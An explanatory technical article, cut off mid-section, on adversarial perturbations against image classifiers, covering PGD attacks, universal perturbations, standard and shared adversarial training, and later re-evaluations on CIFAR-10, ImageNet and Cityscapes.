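# Universality, robustness and detectability of adversarial perturbations under adversarial training

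## Adversarial perturbations, adversarial training and the three questions

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "Labrador". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which apply many simple numerical operations in sequence. Training sets the network's parameters, called weights, by fitting it to labelled pictures. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make such a model give a wrong output. The altered picture usually looks the same as the original to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these changes as "small but intentionally worst-case" and reports that networks often return the wrong label with high confidence.

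Adversarial training is the most direct countermeasure to adversarial perturbations. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to label the attacked pictures correctly. Models trained this way usually resist attack better, but some perturbations still fool them. Researchers have asked whether one such perturbation can fool the model on many pictures, whether it survives ordinary changes such as blur, and whether a separate detector can spot it. Jan Hendrik Metzen, a researcher at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, addressed all three questions in one paper.

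### How an attacker finds a perturbation

Write $x$ for the picture, as a list of $d$ numbers, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the attacked picture is $x+\delta$. Without a limit on $\delta$ the task is trivial, since the attacker could replace the picture with another one. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, epsilon, and allow only perturbations in the set

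$$\Delta = \{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^d : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) uses this definition with $p=2$ and $p=\infty$, and describes it as the most widely studied setting. With $p=\infty$, the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. A budget of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 lets a pixel value of 100 move between 92 and 108. Many papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, which makes the same budget 8/255, or about 0.031. With $p=2$, the budget limits the length of the vector $\delta$, and the attacker may concentrate most of the change in a few pixels.

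Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed the effect of such small changes to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, which a simple calculation can illustrate. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose a model computes its score for a label as a weighted sum of these values, and every weight is either $+m$ or $-m$. An attacker who changes each value by $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as its weight, raises the score by $150{,}528\,\varepsilon m$. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,\varepsilon m$, or $388\,\varepsilon m$. The attacker therefore shifts the score about 388 times as much as random noise of the same size. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they often behave roughly like one close to a given picture.

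To choose the signs, the attacker needs to know how the model reacts to each pixel. A white-box attacker can work this out because they know the network's structure, its weights and, usually, any defence the developer has added. Researchers assume this much knowledge because a defence that works only while the weights stay secret gives little assurance, since weights can leak and attackers can practise on a similar model of their own.

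The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the model's loss $L$, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low score, and the gradient of the loss, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would raise the loss. With the $p=\infty$ budget, each step is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),\, y)\big)\Big).$$

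Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ is the projection, which clips every entry to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, if the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter value for the pixel that began at 100, the attack moves it to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and at the fifth step the projection holds it at 108. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget, keeps every pixel value within its valid range, and stops after a preset number of steps. With the $p=2$ budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens $\delta$ whenever it is longer than $\varepsilon$.

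Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. For a large network, researchers usually can't compute that perturbation, so they report accuracy under PGD or a similar attack. PGD increases the loss but may not reach its maximum, so the true robust accuracy is equal to or lower than the reported value.

### Training against the attack

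Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big].$$

The developer minimises the adversarial risk, which is the expected loss when the attacker picks the worst perturbation for each input separately. In practice, the developer draws a batch of pictures, runs several steps of PGD on each against the current weights, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. The weights will have changed by the time a picture comes up again, so the attack on it starts from scratch. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training with ten steps takes roughly eleven times as long as ordinary training.

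Early adversarial training saved computation by using a single large step to find each perturbation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this method converges to a degenerate minimum, where the loss surface curves so sharply near the training images that the single step no longer points towards a damaging perturbation. The training loss falls because the attack has become weak, and the model remains vulnerable to stronger attacks. Claims about adversarial training should therefore specify the attack used in training.

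Even with a good attack, the gains from adversarial training depend on the conditions. It often lowers the error under attack when the perturbations in training match those in the test in kind and size. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, found a class of visible perturbations for which it helps given enough training data but can do harm when data are scarce. In the more usual setting of barely visible perturbations, the defence is incomplete. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, write that adversarial training leaves classifiers sensitive on a "non-negligible fraction" of inputs.

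### One perturbation for many pictures

PGD as described above computes a new perturbation for every picture, so the attacker needs the picture, and enough time to run the optimisation, before the model processes it. This is easy in a laboratory but hard when, for example, a camera feeds the classifier many frames a second.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that adding the same small vector to natural pictures makes a state-of-the-art network misclassify most of them. In the conference version, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), they stressed that once the vector has been computed, attacking a new picture takes only one addition.

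The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) sets out the formal definition. A universal perturbation $v$ has to satisfy two conditions,

$$\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat k(x+v)\ne \hat k(x)\big] \ge 1-\eta,$$

where $\hat k(x)$ is the label that the model returns, $\mu$ is the distribution from which the pictures come, and $1-\eta$ is the fooling rate that the attacker wants. So "universal" is always relative to a chosen budget and a chosen rate, a point that another survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), makes in a footnote. The second condition also compares the model's label after the change with its own label before it. The correct label does not enter. A fooling rate is for this reason close to an error rate but not identical to it, since the model makes some mistakes on clean pictures too.

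The original algorithm builds $v$ piece by piece from a sample of pictures:

1. Start with $v=0$ and take the first picture $x$.
2. If $x+v$ already gets a different label from $x$, leave $v$ alone.
3. If not, find the smallest extra change that pushes $x+v$ over the decision boundary, the surface in the space of pictures where the model's label switches. For this step the algorithm uses DeepFool, an earlier attack by members of the same group that approximates the boundary by a flat surface and steps to the nearest point on it.
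4. Add the extra change to $v$, project the sum back into the budget, and go on to the next picture.
5. Repeat the whole pass until the fooling rate on the sample reaches the target.

The sample can be a small part of the data, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). The algorithm stops once it finds a vector that meets the target, so different runs give different universal perturbations for the same network.

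The group tested its vectors on pictures it had not used to compute them. According to a blog summary of the paper, *universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), it computed the vectors on pictures from ILSVRC 2012, the competition version of the ImageNet collection, and then added them to 50,000 validation pictures. The group's conference poster, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), shows fooling rates between 78% and 94%, apparently one for each of six networks. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* similarly gives fooling ratios of around 0.8 or more for perturbations whose norm was at most 4% of the picture's norm. For a picture whose brightest value is near 250, 4% is a change of about 10 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. The vectors also generalised, in part, from one network architecture to another.

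Later attacks were at least as effective and took less computation. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, optimised the perturbation vector directly, which reduced the accuracy of several ImageNet networks to below 20% and was 13 times faster than the standard method. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, still treat these perturbations as a serious threat to systems in security-sensitive use.

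The toy calculation above partly explains why such vectors exist. In a model that computes a weighted sum, the worst-case perturbation depends only on the weights, so the same perturbation lowers the score of every picture. It would not fool a two-label linear model on every picture, because a push towards one label makes the pictures that already have that label more secure. With a thousand labels this limit hardly matters, since an attacker who can push nearly all pictures towards one label fools the model on nearly all of them. The poster does report a few "dominant labels" that absorb most of the others.

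Real networks are not linear, so the explanation for them has to come from measurement. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors found that the directions in which pictures lie closest to the decision boundary are strongly correlated across pictures. A random vector drawn from the small subspace spanned by the common directions fooled the network on 38% of pictures, against 10% for a random vector of the same size drawn from the whole space. The algorithm achieves much higher rates, so a shared subspace cannot fully explain its success. Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. later added curvature to the explanation in *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations* (2018). The boundary bends in towards the picture along certain directions that are the same for many pictures, and they proved that small universal perturbations must exist under this condition.

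### Shared and singular perturbations

All of this concerned networks trained in the ordinary way. Metzen's *Universality, Robustness, and Detectability of Adversarial Perturbations under Adversarial Training* studies the perturbations that remain after adversarial training. He calls a perturbation shared if it fools the classifier on many inputs, and singular if it does so on only a small fraction. Universal perturbations are the extreme case of shared ones.

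An attacker could make one perturbation for each of 1,000 test pictures and then try every perturbation on every picture. A perturbation that also works on 600 other pictures is shared, while one that also works on only three others is singular. Perturbations can fall anywhere between these two cases, and the terms "many" and "a small fraction" do not set a cutoff.

In the abstract, Metzen reports the direction of four effects but gives no figures. As of March 2025, his page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, lists no conference, journal or preprint version of the paper, though it does list his 2017 work on detecting perturbations and on universal perturbations against image segmentation. The four findings are therefore best read as well-posed claims that need support from other sources.

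Metzen found that adversarial training is particularly effective at removing universal perturbations. An attacker who must use one perturbation for all inputs can never do more damage than one who can choose a new perturbation for each input, but this doesn't determine how much training helps against each attacker. A plausible mechanism is that attacks on many training images contain some form of the same shared perturbation, so many examples in each batch push the weights in the same corrective direction. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen also concluded that adversarial training is particularly effective against universal perturbations, in a 2019 paper accepted by the International Conference on Computer Vision. The two papers together provide better support than the first alone, though Metzen is an author of both.

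The result for singular perturbations was less encouraging. Adversarial training did not consistently increase robustness against them on unseen inputs. A network with millions of weights can become robust around each training picture through local adjustments that need not carry over to new pictures. For a shared perturbation, the adjustments that work on training pictures are largely the same as those that work on new ones, but for singular perturbations they can differ.

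Metzen then blurred the attacked pictures and changed their brightness and contrast. After adversarial training, these changes more easily stopped the remaining perturbations from fooling the model. An attack on a street camera has to survive similar changes from lighting, distance and focus, so the finding suggests that adversarial training protects physical systems somewhat better than robust accuracy alone would indicate. This applies only to attackers who did not plan for the changes, since others could search for a perturbation that still works after blurring, and might find one.

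The last finding Metzen reports is that even singular perturbations are easy to detect with a detector, a model that labels an input as clean or adversarial. He and three colleagues had trained one earlier, in 2017, as a small network attached to the classifier. A detector can recognise perturbations on pictures outside its training set only if they have something in common, yet a singular perturbation, by definition, hardly works on any picture except its own. Both can be true if the perturbations share a feature that the detector can recognise, such as the texture they add, while their effect on the classifier depends on the details of each picture.

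The three questions all concern how regular the perturbations are that still fool a model after adversarial training. Universality is whether the same perturbation has the same effect on different images. Robustness to blur or brightness changes is whether that effect persists when the perturbation itself varies a little. Detectability is whether the perturbations share a recognisable pattern, whatever their effect. If Metzen is right, adversarial training makes perturbations less universal and less robust but leaves much of their recognisable pattern. A detector could then catch many of the attacks that training fails to stop, at least until attackers optimise against the detector too.

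## How adversarial training weakens universal perturbations

Standard adversarial training attacks each training picture separately and never computes a universal perturbation. Metzen nevertheless found it particularly effective against universal perturbations. Much of the explanation comes from comparing the damage an attacker can do using one perturbation for all pictures with the damage possible using a new one for each picture.

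### Three risks and their order

A risk is a model's expected loss over the distribution that supplies the pictures $x$ and their labels $y$. Mummadi and colleagues use three of them. With $\Delta$ again standing for the set of perturbations within the budget, they are

$$R_{\text{exp}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

$$R_{\text{uni}}(\theta)=\max_{v\in\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(x+v),y)\big],$$

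$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

The expected risk $R_{\text{exp}}$ is the loss without an attack. For the universal risk $R_{\text{uni}}$, the attacker picks one perturbation $v$ and adds it to every image. For the adversarial risk $R_{\text{adv}}$, which is used in adversarial training, the attacker picks a new $\delta$ for each image. The formulas for these last two risks differ only in whether the maximum is outside the expectation, as in $R_{\text{uni}}$, or inside it, as in $R_{\text{adv}}$.

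An attacker who fixes a translucent sticker to a camera lens faces the restriction in the universal risk, because the sticker adds much the same pattern to every picture and the attacker doesn't know which scenes the camera will record. However, Mummadi and colleagues assume that the attacker has white-box access to the model and has other pictures from the same distribution.

The three risks always satisfy

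$$R_{\text{exp}}\le R_{\text{uni}}\le R_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first inequality holds because the zero perturbation lies within the budget. Choosing $v=0$ gives exactly the expected risk, so the maximum over all $v$ can't be lower. For the second inequality, take any fixed $v$ in $\Delta$. On each picture,

$$L(f_\theta(x+v),y)\le\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y),$$

because $v$ is itself one of the candidates on the right. Averaging both sides over all pictures preserves the inequality, so the average loss under $v$ is at most $R_{\text{adv}}$. This is true of every $v$, including the worst one, and hence $R_{\text{uni}}\le R_{\text{adv}}$.

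A toy case shows how much the three can differ. Suppose each input is a single number, either $+1$ (positive class) or $-1$ (negative class), with half of the inputs in each class. The classifier predicts the class from the sign, each error counts as a loss of 1, and the perturbation budget is 1.5.

Without an attack, the error rate is 0. An attacker who must apply the same perturbation to every input can subtract 1.5, which moves $+1$ to $-0.5$ and fools the classifier, but also moves $-1$ to $-2.5$, which the classifier still gets right. Adding 1.5 fools it only on $-1$. No single shift fools the classifier on both classes, so the highest error rate this attacker can cause is 0.5, even with a larger budget. An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each input subtracts 1.5 from every $+1$ and adds 1.5 to every $-1$, which raises the error rate to 1.

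### A loose upper bound

Adversarial training minimises $R_{\text{adv}}$, which is an upper bound on $R_{\text{uni}}$, so it protects against universal perturbations even though it never targets them. For example, if training reduces the adversarial error rate to 10% at some budget, no universal perturbation within that budget can cause more than 10% errors.

The bound is loose, however, and minimising it may reduce accuracy on clean inputs. In the toy case, an attacker who sees the inputs can move both classes to 0, where the classifier must give them the same label, so every classifier has an adversarial error rate of at least 0.5. A classifier that labels everything positive reaches 0.5 and is therefore optimal for adversarial training, but it is wrong on half of the clean inputs. It is also no more robust to universal perturbations than the sign classifier, which has the same universal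 risk of 0.5 but makes no errors on clean inputs.

Developers often limit this loss by mixing clean pictures into the training. The objective then becomes

$$\sigma R_{\text{adv}}+(1-\sigma)R_{\text{exp}},$$

with a weight $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. This weakens the guarantee, since the mixture combines an upper bound on the universal risk with a lower bound on it and may fall on either side. For the sign classifier with $\sigma=0.3$, the objective is 0.3 while the universal risk is 0.5. Because losses are never negative, the universal risk still can't exceed the objective divided by $\sigma$, but for $\sigma=0.3$ that limit is more than three times the objective. The guarantee also presupposes that the attack used in training comes close to the worst case.

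Minimising $R_{\text{uni}}$ directly would avoid the loose bound, but it would require a new universal perturbation after every weight update. Finding one that also works on unseen images takes many images and many steps, and Mummadi and colleagues judged this too computationally demanding to be practical. They looked for a quantity between the two risks that could be minimised with no more computation than ordinary adversarial training.

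### One perturbation per heap

Their method, shared adversarial training, makes small groups of training pictures share a perturbation. They call each group a heap and the number of pictures in it, $s$, the sharedness. One update of the weights proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of $d$ pictures and split it into $d/s$ heaps. A batch of 128 with $s=64$ gives two heaps.
2. Start one random perturbation within the budget for each heap.
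3. Compute the gradient of the loss for every picture in the heap, average these gradients, and move each entry of the perturbation one step in the direction of the average's sign.
4. Clip the perturbation back into the budget, and repeat steps 3 and 4 a few times.
5. Add the finished perturbation to all $s$ pictures in its heap.
6. Update the weights on the perturbed batch, with the loss on clean pictures mixed in according to $\sigma$.

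With $s=1$ this is standard adversarial training. Larger heaps add almost no computation, since PGD already computes a gradient for every picture and the only extra work is averaging the gradients. On CIFAR-10, which has tiny colour pictures in ten classes, one pass through the data took 189 seconds with either method.

A heap perturbation needs to work only on the pictures in its heap. That is why a few PGD steps can suffice, and also why it may be a poor universal perturbation. What matters for the theory is the risk that it defines,

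$$R_s(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{v\in\Delta}\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}L(f_\theta(x_i+v),y_i)\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over random heaps of $s$ pictures. As the heaps double in size, this risk falls towards the universal risk:

$$R_{\text{adv}}=R_1\ge R_2\ge R_4\ge\dots\ge R_d\ge R_{\text{uni}}.$$

When a heap of $2s$ pictures is split into two heaps of $s$, an attacker with one perturbation for each half can do at least as much damage as an attacker with a single perturbation for the whole heap, because the first attacker can use the same perturbation twice. The last inequality holds because a universal perturbation is available for every heap, while a heap attacker may find a better one for the pictures at hand. Mummadi and colleagues attach two conditions to the chain in training: the attack must come close to the optimum on each heap, and each larger heap must be the union of two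 smaller ones.

The toy case gives the chain concrete values. In heaps of two, half of the pairs contain inputs of the same class, and one shift fools the classifier on both. In the remaining pairs it fools the classifier on one of the two, so the expected error rate is

$$\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=0.75.$$

The same calculation gives 0.69 for heaps of four, 0.64 for heaps of eight and 0.55 for heaps of 64, compared with a universal risk of 0.5. Most of the gap has closed by $s=64$. Real networks don't follow this simple formula, but in preliminary experiments Mummadi and colleagues also saw large gains from sharing at small $s$ and diminishing returns beyond 64.

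*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) gives a different chain of upper bounds. A perturbation is $k$-common if it fools the model on at least $k$ inputs. The attacker still chooses a perturbation separately for each input, but only from the $k$-common ones. Fewer perturbations qualify as $k$ rises, so the bound falls, and it remains valid until $k$ exceeds the number of inputs on which the worst universal perturbation fools the model. In the toy case this restriction doesn't tighten the bound, because each of the two shifts fools the classifier on half of all inputs, so the attacker keeps both and can still fool the classifier on every input. Heaps tighten the bound there because they limit the attacker's freedom to match the perturbation to the input.

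### Why the attack's loss needs a cap

An attack that maximises the average loss over a heap of pictures can gain more by making the model extremely confident in a wrong answer on one picture than by fooling it on several. This is possible because the usual loss for classifiers, the cross-entropy $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, has no upper limit. The problem does not arise when the attack targets one picture at a time.

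For example, a heap of four pictures could have two candidate perturbations. The first lowers $p$ to 0.0001 on one picture and leaves it at 0.9 on the other three, so the average loss is about 2.4. The second lowers $p$ to 0.15 on all four and makes a wrong label rank first on each, but its average loss is only about 1.9. The attack would select the first perturbation, even though it fools the model on only one picture.

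Mummadi and colleagues cap each picture's loss at $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.6, so the attack gains nothing by pushing $p$ below 0.2. Under the cap, the first perturbation scores about 0.5 and the second about 1.6, so the attack selects the second, which fools the model on all four pictures. Shafahi and colleagues independently introduced a similar cap for their universal attack.

### Universal robustness and how the search estimates it

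To compare models, Mummadi and colleagues fix an error rate and look for the smallest budget that produces it. The universal robustness of a model at error rate $r$ is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{uni}}(r)=\min\big\{\varepsilon:\ \text{some } v \text{ with } \|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \text{ causes an error rate of at least } r\big\}.$$

They define adversarial robustness in the same way, but with a separate perturbation for each input. For classifiers they set $r$ to 75%, and they state all budgets on a scale of 0 to 255. The choice of $r$ matters because in the toy case a shift of just over 1 causes 50% errors, but no shift of any size causes 75%.

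The rate includes errors the model makes without any attack. A model with 57% clean accuracy already has a 43% error rate, so the attacker has to add only 32 percentage points to reach 75%. For a model with 78% clean accuracy, the attacker has to add about 53 points. The measure therefore makes less accurate models look somewhat less robust.

Nobody can compute exactly the smallest budget at which the attack reaches the target error rate for a large network, so the group used binary search. They started with the interval from 0 to 255, tried the budget in the middle, and ran a universal version of PGD that uses a fresh sample of images at every step. If the attack reached the target error rate, they continued with the lower half of the interval, and otherwise with the upper half. Ten rounds narrow the interval to about 0.25. On CIFAR-10, each round used 200 PGD steps, with the step size decreasing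 over the round. The group built the perturbations from 5,000 validation images and counted errors on 512 test images.

The resulting values are upper bounds, like robust accuracy measured with PGD. If PGD fails to find a suitable perturbation at a budget where one exists, the search moves to larger budgets and returns too large a value.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 experiments used ResNet20, a 20-layer network that reached 93.25% accuracy after ordinary training. A single perturbation of size 14.9 was enough to raise its error rate to 75%. The researchers then trained this network further under 108 settings, which combined nine training budgets from 2 to 26, four values of $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.9, and heap sizes of 1, 8 and 64. Each setting used four PGD steps per batch.

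The ImageNet experiments used only 200 of the classes because the full dataset would have required too much computation. This subset had about 259,000 training images at the original resolution and 10,000 validation images. The starting network was a wide residual network with 77.57% accuracy and a universal robustness of 8.4. The experiments tested the same nine budgets, with $\sigma$ at 0.5 and 1 and heap sizes of 1 and 32. The table shows a selection of these models.

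| Data | Training | Training budget | $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Universal robustness (0 to 255 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | none | 0 | 93.25 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, $s=64$ | 4 | 0.3 | 93.36 | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, $s=64$ | 6 | 0.5 | 92.50 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 2 | 0.3 | 92.16 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, $s=64$ | 14 | 0.7 | 89.94 | 44.1 |
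| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 4 | 0.5 | 89.70 | 38.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Ordinary | none | 0 | 77.57 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared, $s=32$ | 2 | 1.0 | 77.41 | 14.9 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared, $s=32$ | 10 | 1.0 | 72.74 | 25.6 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Standard | 4 | 1.0 | 71.84 | 23.9 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Shared, $s=32$ | 14 | 1.0 | 70.04 | 28.9 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Standard | 8 | 1.0 | 66.72 | 28.9 |

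On CIFAR-10, shared adversarial training raised universal robustness from 14.9 to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 with accuracy at about 90%. On ImageNet, it raised universal robustness from 8.4 to about 15 with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 25.6 with a loss of about five percentage points.

Standard adversarial training also did well, which the authors call surprising. In the table, a CIFAR-10 model trained with a budget of only 2 per pixel value resists universal perturbations of up to 28, at least those the search could find. The authors estimate that standard training on CIFAR-10 is about 5 behind heaps of 64 at equal clean accuracy. Heaps of 8 gave roughly the same results as standard training.

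The group's full results show that this gap varies with accuracy. It is zero at 92.2% accuracy, because the best shared model with at least that accuracy also has a robustness of 28.1. The gap is about 6 near 90% accuracy and 2 at 89.1%. On ImageNet, the authors claim an advantage for sharing only between 67% and 74% accuracy. For two models at about 75% and 76%, standard training is level or very slightly ahead.

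Some of the variation is probably measurement error. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, standard training on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 18, 22 and 26 gave robustness values of 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8. Such similar training runs are unlikely to produce such different models, and the jump would make sense if the search missed a perturbation in the middle run. Such misses can also distort the comparison of methods, which uses the best models from each, because a model can rank among the best when the attack on it failed. The gains over ordinary training are too large and regular to come from such misses, but the advantage of sharing on these two datasets is less certain.

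The ranking held under a second attack, which used the older DeepFool-based algorithm to generate universal perturbations of size 20. Training with heaps of 64 again gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness than standard training.

### A reversal on street scenes

Semantic segmentation is harder to attack because the model labels every pixel of an image, for instance as road, car or pedestrian, so the attacker has to change many decisions at once. Mummadi and colleagues trained a segmentation model on urban street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, with the images reduced to 1,024 by 512 pixels.

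In the paper's main test, the attacker tries to make the model return the label map of one particular street, whatever street the camera shows. The attack succeeds if, on average, more than 95% of the pixels get the label from that map. A universal attack must achieve this on all pictures with a single perturbation. The paper also reports tests of untargeted attacks, which only have to make the labels wrong.

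Training many segmentation models would have taken too much computation, so the paper uses one setting for each method, chosen so that both models performed about equally on clean pictures. Both scored about 45% on the usual measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 49.3% for the undefended model. Standard adversarial training used a budget of 8, and shared adversarial training used a budget of 30 with heaps of five pictures. The next table gives the smallest successful perturbations, again on the scale of 0 to 255.

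| Model | Universal, targeted | Universal, untargeted | Image-specific, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 19.9 | 8.5 | about 3 |
| Standard adversarial training | 62.5 | 25 | 11 |
| Shared adversarial training | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

Shared training is nearly twice as robust as standard training against universal perturbations, but standard training is nearly twice as robust against perturbations made for a single image. This is possible because a low universal risk does not guarantee a low adversarial risk, although the reverse is true. The toy classifier, for example, has a universal risk of 0.5 and an adversarial risk of 1.

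The paper compares the effects of image-specific and universal perturbations on a street scene. The image-specific perturbation both added structure from the target scene, such as vegetation, and weakened existing structure, such as the edges of windowsills. A universal perturbation can only add structure, because its maker doesn't know what the image will contain.

Suppose a windowsill in a picture is a row of pixels 20 units brighter than the wall below it. An attacker who has the picture can remove the edge by darkening the sill by 10 and brightening the wall by 10. The same pattern creates an edge on a plain wall, and it doubles the strength of an edge where the lower pixels are 20 units brighter. A fixed pattern therefore can't cancel edges whose position and direction change from one picture to the next. It can add the same vegetation-like texture to every picture, and the universal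 perturbation in the study had stronger patterns of this sort, which made up for its inability to cancel edges.

Shared perturbations lie between these extremes. The attacker knows every image in the heap, but a single perturbation can change each pixel only by a limited amount, so it can erase less of each image as the heap grows. Shared adversarial training therefore exposes the model mostly to added structure and only a little to the erasure that image-specific attacks also use.

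The explanation fits the numbers, but the evidence for it is limited to visual inspection of perturbations for one picture and one model, and the paper presents it only as a possible explanation. The two training runs also differed in budget and in $\sigma$ as well as in heap size, so the heaps may not be responsible for the whole reversal. The universal attacks were tested on only 16 pictures. A cleaner experiment would vary only the heap size and measure both kinds of robustness each time.

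### Other attacks and later re-evaluations

The group that proposed the defence obtained all the robustness values above, using gradient-based searches. An independent test of standard adversarial training by Shafahi and colleagues supports the main result. They attacked several CIFAR-10 networks with universal perturbations of size 8. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 9.2% for an ordinarily trained network, but only from 87.25% to 86.1% for one trained against PGD. It fell from 91.42% to 51.0% for a network trained against single-step attacks, consistent with the known weakness of single-step training.

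The same test suggests that the search by Mummadi and colleagues may have missed some small perturbations. Their undefended network reached a 75% error rate only at perturbation size 14.9, whereas the one Shafahi and colleagues attacked had an error rate above 90% at size 8. The networks have different architectures, so the comparison is rough. If the search overestimated the undefended network's robustness, the true relative gain from adversarial training could be larger than reported.

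The success of targeted universal perturbations depends heavily on the amount and kind of adversarial training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned six networks against PGD with at most 5% of the training data. The networks still gave the attacker's chosen label to 45.5% of attacked pictures, and clean accuracy fell by 16.8 percentage points. The success rate was 16.7% when the fine-tuning used attacks targeted at the label the attacker would later choose, which a real defender would seldom know. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness, the success rate was only 2.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 11 points. These results confirm that adversarial training can suppress universal perturbations almost entirely, but that a short run on little data is much less effective.

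Metzen's own group did the most thorough re-evaluation. In *Meta Adversarial Training*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) trained networks on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, and attacked them with universal perturbations of up to 20/255. They ran each attack for 2,500 steps, with seven step sizes and three settings for momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They started some attacks from random points, as is usual, and others from real images scaled down to fit the perturbation limit. They also restricted some attacks to smooth patterns and reused perturbations that had worked earlier in the model's training.

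With ordinary training, accuracy fell to 3% under the strongest of these attacks. With standard adversarial training, accuracy was 48% on clean images, 33% when the attack started from a random point, 26% when it started from a real image and 21% in the worst case. Adversarial training therefore still helped, but the usual test, which starts from a random point, overstated accuracy under attack by more than half.

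At 21% accuracy, the model has a 79% error rate, so its universal robustness is below 20 under the 75% criterion. In the 2019 experiments on pictures from the same 200 classes, standard adversarial training with budgets of 18 and 22 reached a universal robustness between 30 and 32 with $\sigma = 1$. Better attacks don't explain all of the drop, because the resolution, network and starting weights differed and the later model was less accurate on clean pictures.

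Metzen and colleagues found no stable settings for shared adversarial training, so they did not test it against these perturbations. Based on the 2019 results, they expected it to do slightly better than standard adversarial training, but they did not confirm this with their stronger attacks.

The researchers tested shared adversarial training against universal patches, which completely replace a small area of the picture, in this case a square of 24 by 24 pixels that covers 14% of it. After retraining for this attack, shared and standard adversarial training each kept 6% accuracy in the worst case, compared with 2% for ordinary training. From a random start, the attack found the damaging patches with only a few combinations of step size and momentum, so an evaluator who tried a single combination could easily have judged the models robust. The researchers suspect that some earlier work overestimated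 robustness for this reason.

Testing a network against many attacks can't rule out a better one. Certification replaces the attack with a calculation that bounds the model's output over every perturbation within the budget, which gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack. In one comparison by Xu and Singh, networks trained with existing methods of universal adversarial training, not including shared adversarial training, had a certified accuracy of 1.51% against universal perturbations, while a network trained for certification reached 35.62%. Because the calculation is conservative and works poorly on networks that weren't trained for it, the low figure doesn't mean that attackers can fool the first networks on 98% of pictures. But the only evidence for almost all of the robustness claimed for such networks is that the attacks tried so far have failed.

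## Other ways to train a model against universal perturbations

Training directly on universal perturbations was too slow for Mummadi and colleagues, so they shared perturbations within heaps instead. In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) also ruled out computing a new universal perturbation for every batch, because it takes several orders of magnitude longer than computing a perturbation for a single image. Other defences differ mainly in how they avoid this long computation.

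### A fixed set computed in advance

The cheapest option is to compute a few universal perturbations $v_1,\dots,v_k$ against the finished model and then train it further on pictures that carry one of them. This minimises

$$R_{\text{fixed}}(\theta)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(x+v_j),y)\big]\;\le\;R_{\text{uni}}(\theta).$$

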